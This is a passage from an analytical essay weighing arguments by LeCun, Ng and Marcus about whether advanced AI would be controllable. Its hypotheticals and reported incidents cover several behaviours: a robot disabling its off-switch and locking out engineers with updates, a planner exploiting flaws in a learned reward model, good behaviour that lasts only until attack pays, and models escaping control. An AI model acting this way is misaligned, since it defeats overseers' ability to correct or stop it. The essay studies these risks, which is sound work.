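A single penalty stops the robot from attacking anyone, but the robot then locks the door, which the penalty's designer didn't anticipate. A broader penalty prevents that too. A designer can check every action when there are only three, but a machine operating in the world has far more options than anyone can list. LeCun thinks engineers can cover the important ones and fix the rest as problems appear. Russell thinks there is no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it.

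Russell instead proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people value, so that it avoids disturbing things whose value is unclear. If the robot in the second row assigned a 5% chance to people minding a locked door as much as an injury, locking it would be worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the robot would leave the door alone without needing a rule about doors. The same caution could make the robot useless. If it assigned a 1% chance to people minding fetching coffee as much as an injury, fetching would be worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the robot would do better standing still.

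### LeCun's other replies

LeCun offered four more replies in the same comment. One was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to preserve itself, so people can turn it off. That is correct, but the robot presses the button before the delivery, and Olds's stock-market AI never finishes its task.

He also wrote that designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared, much as education and laws adjust people's objectives. But a machine maximising its present objective would usually score worse on that objective if somebody changed it. A robot with a reason to lock out a person who might switch it off has a similar reason to lock out an engineer bringing an update. People can rely on later corrections only if the original objective already makes the machine accept them.

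LeCun's remaining replies were that a superintelligent machine could be defeated by force. People could attack its body or hardware, just as a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. If that failed, he argued, a second machine designed only to neutralise the first would win every time, given similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". Chess programs support this, since they beat far more general systems at chess, but they are built for a known game. A defending machine would have to specialise against an attack that it might not be able to foresee.

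Zador added that killing people would be a poor plan for a robot that was not omnipotent, because the people or their protector robots might retaliate. In the example, an attack with a 5% chance of destroying the robot would be worth 0.95, so the robot would not attempt it. Russell called the armed protectors "frankly terrifying", and Yoshua Bengio argued that they would have weapons and could themselves have the wrong values. LeCun answered that the protectors would resemble police more than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems.

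Later in the argument, LeCun said that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in drives, and asked how else one could explain why orangutans do not dominate. In the coffee example, the robot's motive is weak because pressing the button gains it only 0.01. A perfect optimiser acts on any gain, however small, but an animal or a roughly trained machine may not. LeCun's point is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent system will seek power, but it is less reassuring about systems that people build specifically to find the best plan.

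### Facebook's own objective

Russell argued that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this "makes my point for me". He said Facebook had changed the objective because it was wrong, and that the system given that objective was extremely powerful, though not very intelligent, because it reached billions of people for hours every day.

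LeCun found the story unremarkable because the company had taken measures against the bad side effects, as society does with laws and contracts. Facebook did correct the objective, which supports him. But the mistake itself supports Russell, because capable, well-funded engineers had made it. Avoiding such mistakes therefore takes more than not being stupid. The correction is also weak evidence about machines that might resist being edited, since a ranking system does nothing to stop engineers from editing it.

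By the end, LeCun thought the two sides agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity. He considered this unlikely, because "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. In his view, fossil fuel companies came close to endangering humanity by pursuing profit, though nobody designed them to do so.

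Bengio summed up the disagreement as being about whether people could handle misaligned values. He thought it was reasonable to expect that they could, but not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell was unwilling to take such a risk with humanity's existence. The figure is Bengio's illustration, and LeCun did not adopt it. If it were right, LeCun's estimate of the risk if advanced AI arrives would be 0.1%, and his overall estimate could be no higher, even if he were certain that it would arrive. Part of his dispute with Russell would then be about whether to accept a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to eight million expected deaths.

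Bengio also raised a problem that better objectives don't solve, which is that a single person could release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. Richard Mallah, another participant, mentioned the commercial pressure to sell AI before it is safe enough. Even if a sensible builder could easily add safeguards, as LeCun argues, other builders might not add them.

### Turbojets and gradual progress

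LeCun accepts that there will be mistakes. In 2019 he noted that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He makes the same point when he compares AI with the turbojet. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that engineers usually build a prototype of a new technology, try it on a small scale, fix the problems and only then deploy it widely, after which governments set standards. According to 박, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

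This method has made flying very safe because a crash kills a limited number of people and investigators can then find the cause. Bengio objected in 2019 that as systems become more powerful, each error does more harm and the systems get better at exploiting gaps in their objectives. People would then have little time or warning to react.

Gradual progress helps only if a weak system fails in ways that reveal what a stronger one would do. The coffee robot might give no such warning. While an attack carries a 5% chance of retaliation, the robot behaves perfectly, because it has a 95% chance of achieving its objective if it attacks and a 99% chance if it doesn't. Suppose its abilities improve slowly and the chance of retaliation falls a little each year. Its behaviour stays the same until that chance drops below 1%, when attacking becomes the better choice. The robot had the same objective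 throughout, so its years of good behaviour were no evidence that it was safe.

Real AI systems come in many versions and misjudge their chances, and some would probably try to escape human control and fail long before they could succeed. LeCun's argument is strongest when people can count on these early failures and treat them as warnings.

### The design of 2022

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described a machine that would learn and plan more as animals and people do. He now calls the approach objective-driven AI. He presented it as a position paper rather than a finished technical proposal. One module, the configurator, prepares the others for the task at hand, and the machine then works in a cycle:

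1. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
2. The actor, which does the planning, proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow. Because the world is not fully predictable, it has to be able to represent several possible futures.
4. The cost module assigns each predicted state a number called its energy, which is higher for worse states.
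5. The actor adjusts the sequence until it finds the one with the lowest expected energy, carries out the first action or the first few, and starts again.

The energy has two parts:

energy of a state = intrinsic cost + the critic's estimate of future intrinsic cost

The intrinsic cost, which contains the machine's basic drives, is fixed in advance, and the machine cannot alter it by learning. The cost could be low when a legged robot is standing up or when people nearby are happy, and high near a fire or when the robot is holding a dangerous tool. The critic, however, learns to predict intrinsic costs, using past states in the machine's memory and the costs that followed them. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes changes in the critic as the way culture, norms and other people influence the machine.

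LeCun's design builds safety into the cost module. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violating "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the things that raise the intrinsic cost. LeCun calls these constraints guardrails. If a robot evaluated a route to the coffee that would scald somebody, the world model would predict the injury, the cost module would assign it a high energy, and the actor would drop the plan before the robot moved.

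In an interview with James Manyika of Google, published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that a "pure" LLM produces its output one piece at a time, without searching for the output that best meets an objective. He acknowledged that some newer systems generate many candidates and use a second network to choose among them, but he considers this a primitive form of search. Search is central to his own design, and engineers decide what the machine searches for.

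That is an advantage, but it also makes LeCun's machine resemble Russell's coffee robot more closely than an LLM does. Both search for the actions that best satisfy a fixed objective. In 2019 LeCun answered Russell partly by saying that existing systems didn't work like this. People trained them on an objective in advance, and the systems then ran without using it, so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. The machine he proposed in 2022 could invent new strategies, and its safety would depend on what its objective contained.

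The world model does not remove this dependence. Prediction is surely necessary for safety, as Nam reports LeCun argued in Seoul, but it is not enough. The coffee robot also has to predict consequences to know what the button does.

LeCun's design also seems to conflict with his insistence in 2019 that people must be able to update a machine's objective. In 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and to "external modifications", to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Allowing changes to the cost would let people correct its mistakes, but could also make it worse. The critic can't resolve this conflict, because it learns to predict the intrinsic cost and can't supply a value that the intrinsic cost lacks. LeCun may mean only that the machine and outsiders can't alter the cost, while engineers can replace it in the next version, but the machine would still have to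 let them do so.

### Steven Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes (2023) gives the most detailed criticism of the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes works full time on how to give brain-like AI safe motives, and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what advanced AI will look like. He argues that LeCun never says exactly what should go into the intrinsic cost, and that LeCun's few suggestions would probably produce a machine that tried to escape human control.

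LeCun suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, some of which are direct causes for concern. Byrnes argues that a machine with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure no human can refuse to recharge it. Deleting these drives would not be enough, because the machine may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive to gain control.

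LeCun describes the drives that are supposed to make the machine kind in only a few phrases, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes tried to work out how an engineer could build them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby was feeling joy or pain. Engineers would train a neural network to predict the scores, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagined an AI that strapped people to beds and gave them heroin until they deliriously praised it without end. Its video would get the highest scores for company, joy and praise, and the lowest for pain.

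This outcome illustrates a gap that a planner would tend to find, though he does not predict that it will happen. The network's score stands in for human welfare, and the critic's forecast stands in for the future score. Both are learned from ordinary situations and may be badly wrong in strange ones. If one plan in a million receives a good score by mistake, a planner that examines ten million plans will find about ten such plans, and it will choose one if its mistaken score is the highest. Bengio described a similar problem in 2019, when LeCun suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other powerful AI systems. Bengio replied that learned judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained to get high scores from a judge that never changes ends up producing only one kind of output.

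Byrnes makes a good case that LeCun has not shown the machine to be controllable. His prediction that it would try to escape is less certain, because he had to guess how LeCun would build the part LeCun left unspecified. Byrnes also admits that some solution probably exists, since people have brains of roughly this design and are sometimes kind. He estimates that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but says nobody knows how to write them.

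LeCun could fairly answer that a position paper leaves every component vague, but Byrnes anticipated this reply. He wrote that if somebody proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and spent only a few sentences on whether it would care about people, nobody would treat that question as one more detail to work out later.

LeCun did not take part in the discussion below Byrnes's post, but others defended his design or suggested repairs. One reader objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's abstract representations rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce one source of error but would make the scoring harder, because people would have to label the machine's own concepts, which keep changing as it learns. Another suggestion was to train separate networks to translate those concepts into readable text, and to slow the machine's learning so that people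 could keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), named after the hierarchical world model in LeCun's design, proposes further changes that might answer the criticism. These replies give some reason to think engineers could make a machine like LeCun's safe, but they rely on additions to his design, which suggests that the 2022 version was not sufficient.

### The sex of angels

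One argument LeCun made in 2019 depends on timing, unlike his others. He wrote that until there was "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous and reasonably intelligent machines, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", a traditional image of a pointless debate. In 2023 he said on Twitter that aligning AI would be manageable, but that any such claim was speculation until somebody had a design for human-level AI.

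If nobody can say anything useful about the safety of a machine that hasn't been designed, LeCun's own optimism about its safety was speculation too.

Russell called the argument very weak. He said the problem arises in any system that gets better at optimising a fixed objective, so there was no need to know how a future system would work. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said machines that devised new strategies existed in games and simple simulations, but their learning methods were far too inefficient for the real world.

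That was a reasonable description of AI in 2019, but it no longer is, because AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision. LeCun supplied at least the beginning of a design in 2022. He can still say that it is incomplete, and he told Manyika that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" were needed before advanced machine intelligence. But there is now enough of a design to debate, as Byrnes's critique showed.

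### If LLMs reach human level first

LeCun's argument that AI will be controllable is mostly about machines that no one has built yet. But in 2024 he agreed with critics who called LLMs uncontrollable, and in February 2026, replying to Bengio, he called them "intrinsically unsafe". He and Bengio therefore disagree less than they did in 2019. Bengio fears systems of this kind, and LeCun is reassured mainly by his belief that they will not become capable enough to be a serious threat.

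His remark in Seoul is narrower than the reversal it sounds like. According to 박, he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs, or train them further on chosen examples, not to give dangerous answers. But LeCun told Manyika he thinks fine-tuning can never be complete, because developers can train a model on common questions but "there's always a long tail of other questions and prompts" for which nobody has prepared it. He was talking about wrong answers, but the same limit applies to dangerous ones, so fine-tuning can make an LLM safer without making it reliably safe. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but if human-level agents took a billion actions a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures a day.

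LeCun has also made a mathematical argument against LLMs. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from one. But agents that run their own code, detect a failure and try again can recover from errors, which helps to explain how they finish long tasks. The argument has therefore been a poor guide to what LLM-based systems can do, though they may still lack a dependable way of staying within limits.

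LeCun told Forlini that in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the barriers meant to contain them were "horribly designed". This is consistent with his view that good engineering prevents such incidents. But the agents he describes also resemble the coffee robot, which has no malice and pursues its task by means that nobody has effectively ruled out. In 2019 he thought that only a fantasy world would contain people clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to omit the safeguards. In 2026, however, he said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

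If human-level AI came from LLMs after all, his premises would fare differently:

| LeCun's premise | Does it depend on the date? | Would it hold for human-level AI built from LLMs? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence brings no drive to dominate | No | In part. LLMs did not evolve, but they learn from text by people who have such drives |
| Engineers can put safety terms in the objective | No | Mostly not, because a pure LLM does not check each action against an explicit cost |
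| People can correct the objective | No | In part, through further training |
| Defensive AI can stop rogue AI | No | Only if the defenders are more reliable than the systems they guard against |
| Progress is gradual, so people can fix errors | No, though faster progress leaves less time | In part |
| Without a design, the debate is premature | Yes | No, because the design would exist |

LeCun would also have to rely more on his promise that people will not build a machine they know to be unsafe. Companies already sell systems that he calls intrinsically unsafe. That may be tolerable while the systems are weak, but it does not suggest that the companies would stop as the systems grew stronger.

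LeCun's view of LLMs therefore leads him to both a late timeline and a low risk estimate. An example with invented numbers shows how this shared cause can mislead. Suppose someone is 90% sure that human-level AI needs a new, controllable design and allows a 10% chance that LLMs will be enough. LeCun has not published numbers of his own.

| | A new design is needed | LLMs are enough |
|---|---|---|
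| Probability | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of human-level AI by 2035 | 5% | 90% |
| Risk of extinction once it arrives, whatever the date | 0.1% | 10% |

The chance that human-level AI arrives by 2035 is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%. LLMs account for 9 of those percentage points, so if human-level AI did arrive by 2035, there would be a two in three chance that it was built from LLMs. The risk given early arrival is therefore ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 0.1%, or about 6.7%. If human-level AI is certain to arrive eventually, the same calculation for arrival after 2035 gives about 0.2%.

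This person's risk estimate is about 30 times higher if advanced AI arrives early, although the date doesn't change the risk from either kind of machine. An interviewer who asked only "What if it came by 2035?" would hear the estimate jump and might conclude that it had been low because advanced AI seemed far off. Also asking about the design would show that the estimate depends on it. The person would put the risk at 0.1% for a machine of the new design, even if it arrived in 2035, and at 10% for an LLM-based one, even if it took until 2060.

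## Andrew Ng: from distant arrival to no plausible path to extinction

Andrew Ng led the Google Brain research team, co-founded the online education company Coursera and was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Unlike LeCun, who bases much of his confidence on an AI design that nobody has built, Ng favours no particular design, and his reasons have changed more over the years. Around 2015 he mostly said that the danger was too far away to work on, but since 2023 he has mostly said that nobody can explain how AI would cause extinction.

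### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made his best-known remark on the subject in 2015. Montgomery (2023), in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, quotes him as saying, "There could be a race of killer robots in the far future." But Ng saw no more reason at the time to work on preventing this than to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

Ng was saying that the danger was distant and that work on it was premature. He did not say that killer robots were impossible, or that they would be safe if they came. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he admitted robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He did not object to others forming a committee to study the problem, but said "I don't want to be on it".

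*AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes another version of the remark, in which Ng adds that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". That is true only if the time left is longer than the time needed to find a solution, so a distant date alone isn't enough to establish it.

Stuart Russell attacked this assumption in his book *Human Compatible*, and in an article based on it. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, pointed out that the right time to start depends both on when a problem will arrive and on how long a solution will take:

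latest safe starting date = arrival date − time needed to prepare

If human-level AI arrives in 2060 and making it safe takes 10 years, work can wait until 2050, but if it takes 45 years, work should have started in 2015, the year of Ng's remark. Nobody knows how long it will take, so Russell compared the situation to finding an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. People would start work at once because they couldn't say how long they would need.

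Russell also thought the Mars comparison was wrong, because companies and governments are spending huge sums to make AI more capable, while nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He suggested comparing AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Ng could answer that astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and mass, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what human-level AI would look like. That difference would justify a small research effort rather than an emergency project, but not the promise that there is plenty of time, which Russell's reply refutes. The reply does not, however, show that the risk is high, because Ng's remark was not about how high it was.

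Even in 2015, Ng had a second reason not to worry. He told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown because intelligence is different from sentience, and software could become more intelligent without being about to become sentient. This distinction does not depend on when advanced AI arrives, but it answers only the fear that a machine will become sentient and turn malicious. It does not address Russell's coffee robot, which would press its button whether or not it felt anything.

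### A search for an explanation

In June 2023 Ng shifted from discussing when advanced AI would arrive to questioning whether it could cause human extinction. Hinton, Bengio and other researchers had just signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter in his newsletter *The Batch*, Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He compared the fear to past panics over new technologies, such as the fear that elevators caused brain fever. But he respected some of the people who had signed, and promised to talk to them and report back.

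Hinton was one of the people he talked to. According to Analytics India Magazine, the two said that AI researchers needed to reach a consensus on risk, as climate scientists had on climate change. Ng reported in *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023) that they also agreed that LLMs understand the world to some extent. His main evidence was Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. Its internal activity still came to represent the position of the pieces and the legal moves.

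This sets Ng apart from LeCun, who expects human-level AI to take a long time partly because he thinks LLMs lack an adequate model of the world. Ng thinks they do build one, so a low opinion of LLMs doesn't explain his calm as well as it explains LeCun's.

In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), Ng reported that the people he consulted had described two main routes to extinction. Somebody might use AI to create a biological weapon, or an AI might wipe out humanity inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. Ng found both accounts "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to saying that "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us.

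This argument depends on what people can imagine, not on when AI arrives. If nobody can describe a way for AI to kill everyone, that is as true of AI in 2030 as in 2070.

### Steering corporations and states

Ng gave a more positive reason for optimism in two talks at Stanford that year. In the first, which Readwise reproduces, he accepted that AI will be more powerful than any person. But he argued that corporations and nation states already are, by far, and that people have long experience of steering them so that they mostly benefit humanity. In the second, in October, he added the example of aeroplanes, which no pilot fully controls because the wind pushes them about. Early aeroplanes killed many people, and engineers learned from the crashes. In STVP's *The Near Future of AI* (2024), a transcript from Stanford's entrepreneurship centre, he admits that he can't prove superintelligent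 AI won't be dangerous.

The comparison with corporations and states doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives either, and it is a reply to the claim that people can never control anything more powerful than themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman has used it too. In remarks quoted in *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, he said that people are already good at working with institutions far more capable than one person, as long as there is "a reasonably level playing field".

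But states are a mixed example, since some have killed millions of people. Corporations and states also consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and who think no faster than the people watching them. A government needs thousands of people to cooperate before it can do something terrible. An AI that could do their work would remove that check, so experience with institutions may be a poor guide to AI.

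In the first talk, Ng also dismissed the idea that AI could become superintelligent overnight, and said that slow development would give people "plenty of time" to provide oversight. This combines the Mars argument with the argument from gradual progress that LeCun also uses, and it would be weaker if AI arrived early.

Ng's timeline had shortened a great deal by the 2023 talk, in which he expected AGI in perhaps 30 to 50 years, or longer. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) had reported his view that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, and he gave the same range for general intelligence in Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*.

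If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median of 300 years gives about a 21% chance of arrival within a century, and a median of 40 years gives about 82%. With nothing else changed, Ng's estimate of the risk over a century should have roughly quadrupled. Instead he went from granting that killer robots might appear in the far future to seeing no meaningful risk of extinction.

This suggests that his low estimate did not depend on a distant date. The evidence isn't conclusive, because "hundreds or thousands of years" was an offhand range and a tiny number would still be tiny if it were multiplied by four.

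### One in 10 million

In his December 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng wrote that he did not see "any plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction". Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he warned that people overestimate the probability of disasters they can picture. He proposed listing the steps a disaster requires, estimating the probability of each and multiplying the results, rather than averaging experts' opinions. He used numerical estimates to illustrate this method for an AI takeover that causes human extinction within 100 years.

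| Step | Ng's estimate | Ng's grounds | If human-level AI arrived within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 0.1% | AI systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm | Holds only if this behaviour lasts as systems become more capable |
| Other leading AI systems do not raise the alarm or stop it | Less than 1% | Companies, universities and others are getting better at identifying risks | Weaker, because people would have less time to build defences |
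| The rogue AI gains the ability to kill everyone | Less than 1% | Safeguards surround nuclear weapons and other tools that could make Earth uninhabitable | Mostly holds, unless the AI finds another method |

The product is 0.1% × 1% × 1%, or one in 10 million. Ng noted that at that rate, this kind of disaster would happen about once in a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but said he believed the risk was vanishingly small in any case.

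None of the three steps is the arrival of advanced AI, and Ng wrote that the last would be very hard "even for a future AI". Expecting AGI to arrive late could still have lowered his figures a little. If he thought AGI was at least as likely as not to arrive within 100 years, which fits his timeline of 30 to 50 years, his estimate of the risk given arrival would be at most double his overall figure, or one in five million. His overall figure would be consistent with a 10% risk given arrival only if he put the chance of AGI arriving within 100 years at one in a million or less.

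Comparing Ng with Hinton gives the same result. The lower end of Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate is a million times Ng's. If Ng gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving and Hinton gave it 100%, that would explain a factor of two, or about 5% of the gap on a log scale. The rest comes from what they expect advanced AI to do.

Ng's estimate depends heavily on how the steps are related. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. Companies train their leading systems in similar ways, so a flaw that makes one go rogue may be present in the others, which would then be less likely to stop it. And a rogue AI that has escaped detection is probably unusually capable, so it has a better chance of getting weapons. Keeping Ng's first figure but raising the second to 50% and the third to 10% gives one in 20,000, or 500 times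 his answer.

The first figure also has to include the combined risk from every leading system released over a century. If five companies each released one a year, there would be 500 systems, and each could have only about a two in a million chance of going rogue in this way.

Part of Ng's evidence for the first step was an experiment he described in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023). He gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a pretend function that would start a global nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and pointed out that humans were the biggest cause. GPT-4 never called the function, however he worded the request, and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign.

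The result counts against the old fear that an AI would follow an instruction literally because it didn't understand what people meant. It is weaker evidence about a system that understands but has other aims, or that can tell when it is being tested. Buntz (2026) reported in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that, by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts of their models occasionally escaping control. None of those models was trying to wipe out humanity, so Ng's first step had not happened. But the incidents show that a model can know what people want and still do something else.

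Ng thought deliberate misuse deserved more study than accidental extinction. He expected AI to give only limited help with a biological attack, because planning is one part of a long process. If AI did all the work of a step that took 10% of the effort, the other 90% would remain. This argument was about the AI of 2023, and it weakens as AI becomes able to help with more of the steps. Ng suggested that a warning sign would be drug companies producing many new cures quickly and cheaply, because well-funded companies should be able to do this before terrorists can produce new diseases. The sign would be less useful if there were little time between the two.

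### Why other people worry

Ng has also tried to explain why knowledgeable people believe in a danger he can't see. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his Halloween letter of 2024, he argued that people have incentives to issue warnings, which attract attention and investors and encourage governments to burden a company's competitors with regulation. He also thought people who begin with mild warnings may become more alarmist because others reward them for it, and then feel bound to stay consistent.

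SiliconANGLE (2023) had already quoted Ng as saying that some large technology firms were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. In September 2026 he called the warnings science fiction and a PR wave meant to shape regulation, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026).

These explanations don't depend on when advanced AI arrives, but they also aren't evidence about the risk, since a company can profit from a warning that is true. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, most major technology executives play down the risk of extinction, which is hard to reconcile with an industry campaign. The wish to stay consistent could also affect Ng, who has publicly dismissed fears of killer robots since 2015. He acknowledged in the 2024 letter that other people's motives are hard to guess and that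 arguments about the substance matter most.

### Ng's timeline in 2026

In February 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reported that Ng still expects AGI to take decades and that he defines it as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive.

A month earlier, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he had proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" to settle the matter. The AI gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-calling software, and a judge designs several days of work that is not revealed in advance. The judge might, for instance, train the AI as a call centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng complained that companies claim to be close to AGI by choosing a much lower bar.

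The test is fairer than most, because developers can't train a model for tasks they haven't seen. But it requires less than Ng's definition of AGI, since an AI that could never learn to drive could still pass. An AI could therefore do most remote office work, and much of an AI company's work, while Ng's AGI remained decades away. Such an AI would already be capable enough to raise most of the worries about controlling AI.

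Ng appeared with Hinton and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li at the AI4 conference in August 2026. According to Buntz, Ng said that AI lacks the "massive amount of context" everyone has from decades of conversations and experience, and that he saw no plausible path for AI to close that gap "for many decades". He also rejected the story of AI as "a separate species that could take over the world".

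The remark about context suggests that AGI will arrive late, though it is not a forecast. It is also not an obvious reason to expect safety. An AI that knew less than people do about their businesses and lives might be worse at deceiving them, but it would also be more likely to misunderstand what they wanted.

Ng used the phrase "plausible path" about extinction in 2023 and about context in 2026. Both times, he thought something was unlikely because he couldn't see how it would happen, so the same reasoning may lie behind both his late date and his low risk estimate. He has misjudged progress this way before. In October 2023 he told the Stanford audience that he was not convinced reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, was near a breakthrough. Less than a year later, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems.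 Ng's main example, though, was robotics, where he thought there was too little data.

### If human-level AI came within five years

Ng doesn't seem to have answered this question directly. He came closest in the Stanford talks, where he said that people would be able to steer AI more powerful than any person, and in the Senate statement's remark about "a future AI". He did not suppose in any of them that such AI would arrive soon.

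Most of Ng's later case would hold even if advanced AI arrived early, because an early date would not make it easier to describe a route to extinction or to kill every human being. He could no longer argue that there is plenty of time, and his second step would be weaker because it relies on people getting better at detecting dangerous systems. But even if early arrival made each of his three steps ten times as likely, their combined probability would be one in 10,000, still a thousandth of the bottom of Hinton's range.

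If human-level AI arrived early, it would probably have come from LLMs. Ng's case for low risk would then hold up better than that of LeCun, who calls LLMs intrinsically unsafe. Ng is reassured by how well LLMs already behave, and that evidence would be more relevant to a human-level system of the same kind than to an unknown design from the 2060s.

### How much it matters that nobody can describe the path

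The main objection to Ng's later case is that failing to imagine a path to extinction is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially when the AI may be more intelligent than the person imagining it. Russell wrote that we can no more switch off a superintelligent machine than beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". A beginner playing AlphaGo can't say which moves will beat them, but can be sure of losing. The animals that people drove to extinction couldn't have described how it would happen either.

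How much a failed search for a path to extinction should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to find any that existed. Suppose someone initially sees a 10% chance that such a path exists. If a search like Ng's had a 50% chance of finding an existing path, finding nothing lowers that estimate to about 5%. If it had a 90% chance, the estimate falls to about 1%. Lowering it to one in 10 million would require a search that misses an existing path only about once in a million times, and no round of conversations with experts is that reliable.

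Ng's best reply is that the Go example is circular. We know that AlphaGo is trying to win and that skill at Go is all it needs, but whether an AI would try to harm people, and whether intelligence would be enough to succeed, are in dispute. Hinton's warning about subgoals, which Ma reported, is an answer to the first point. Hinton said the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". Ng can fairly object that this offers a motive but doesn't explain how an AI would succeed.

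The reply is strongest on the method of extinction. People live on every continent, and killing all of them would take physical weapons, factories or organisms, which other people can guard. That obstacle exists whether or not anyone can guess an AI's plans. But it only suggests that extinction would be difficult with the methods we know about, and AI has begun to find things that experts had missed, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Finding a counterexample takes no factory or laboratory, though, so it is better evidence that an AI could think of a new method than that it could carry one out.

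## Gary Marcus: doubts about extinction, alarm about catastrophe

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is one of the best-known critics of LLMs. He agrees with LeCun that they are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and for years he considered human extinction from AI very unlikely. Both views fit the profile of a long-timeline skeptic, but he also thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and he wants liability laws and international treaties.

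### Two kinds of disaster

In a 2023 post, Marcus took p(doom) to mean the chance that humans go extinct soon, "say in the next hundred years". He distinguished it from p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills 1% or more of the population, or about 80 million people today. By his estimate, Covid killed about one person in 1,000, a tenth of that threshold. The Second World War exceeded the threshold, killing roughly 3% of the people then alive.

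Extinction would require killing "every human in every nook and cranny on earth", which Marcus thinks would be hard even for someone trying to do it. A catastrophe would require less, because AI could start a crisis that people then make worse. In one of his examples, criminals bet on a fall in the stock market and use AI to shut down the American power grid and internet. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into a war. The AI needs no aims of its own, because criminals direct it and the killing is done by armies.

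### How weak AI could do great harm

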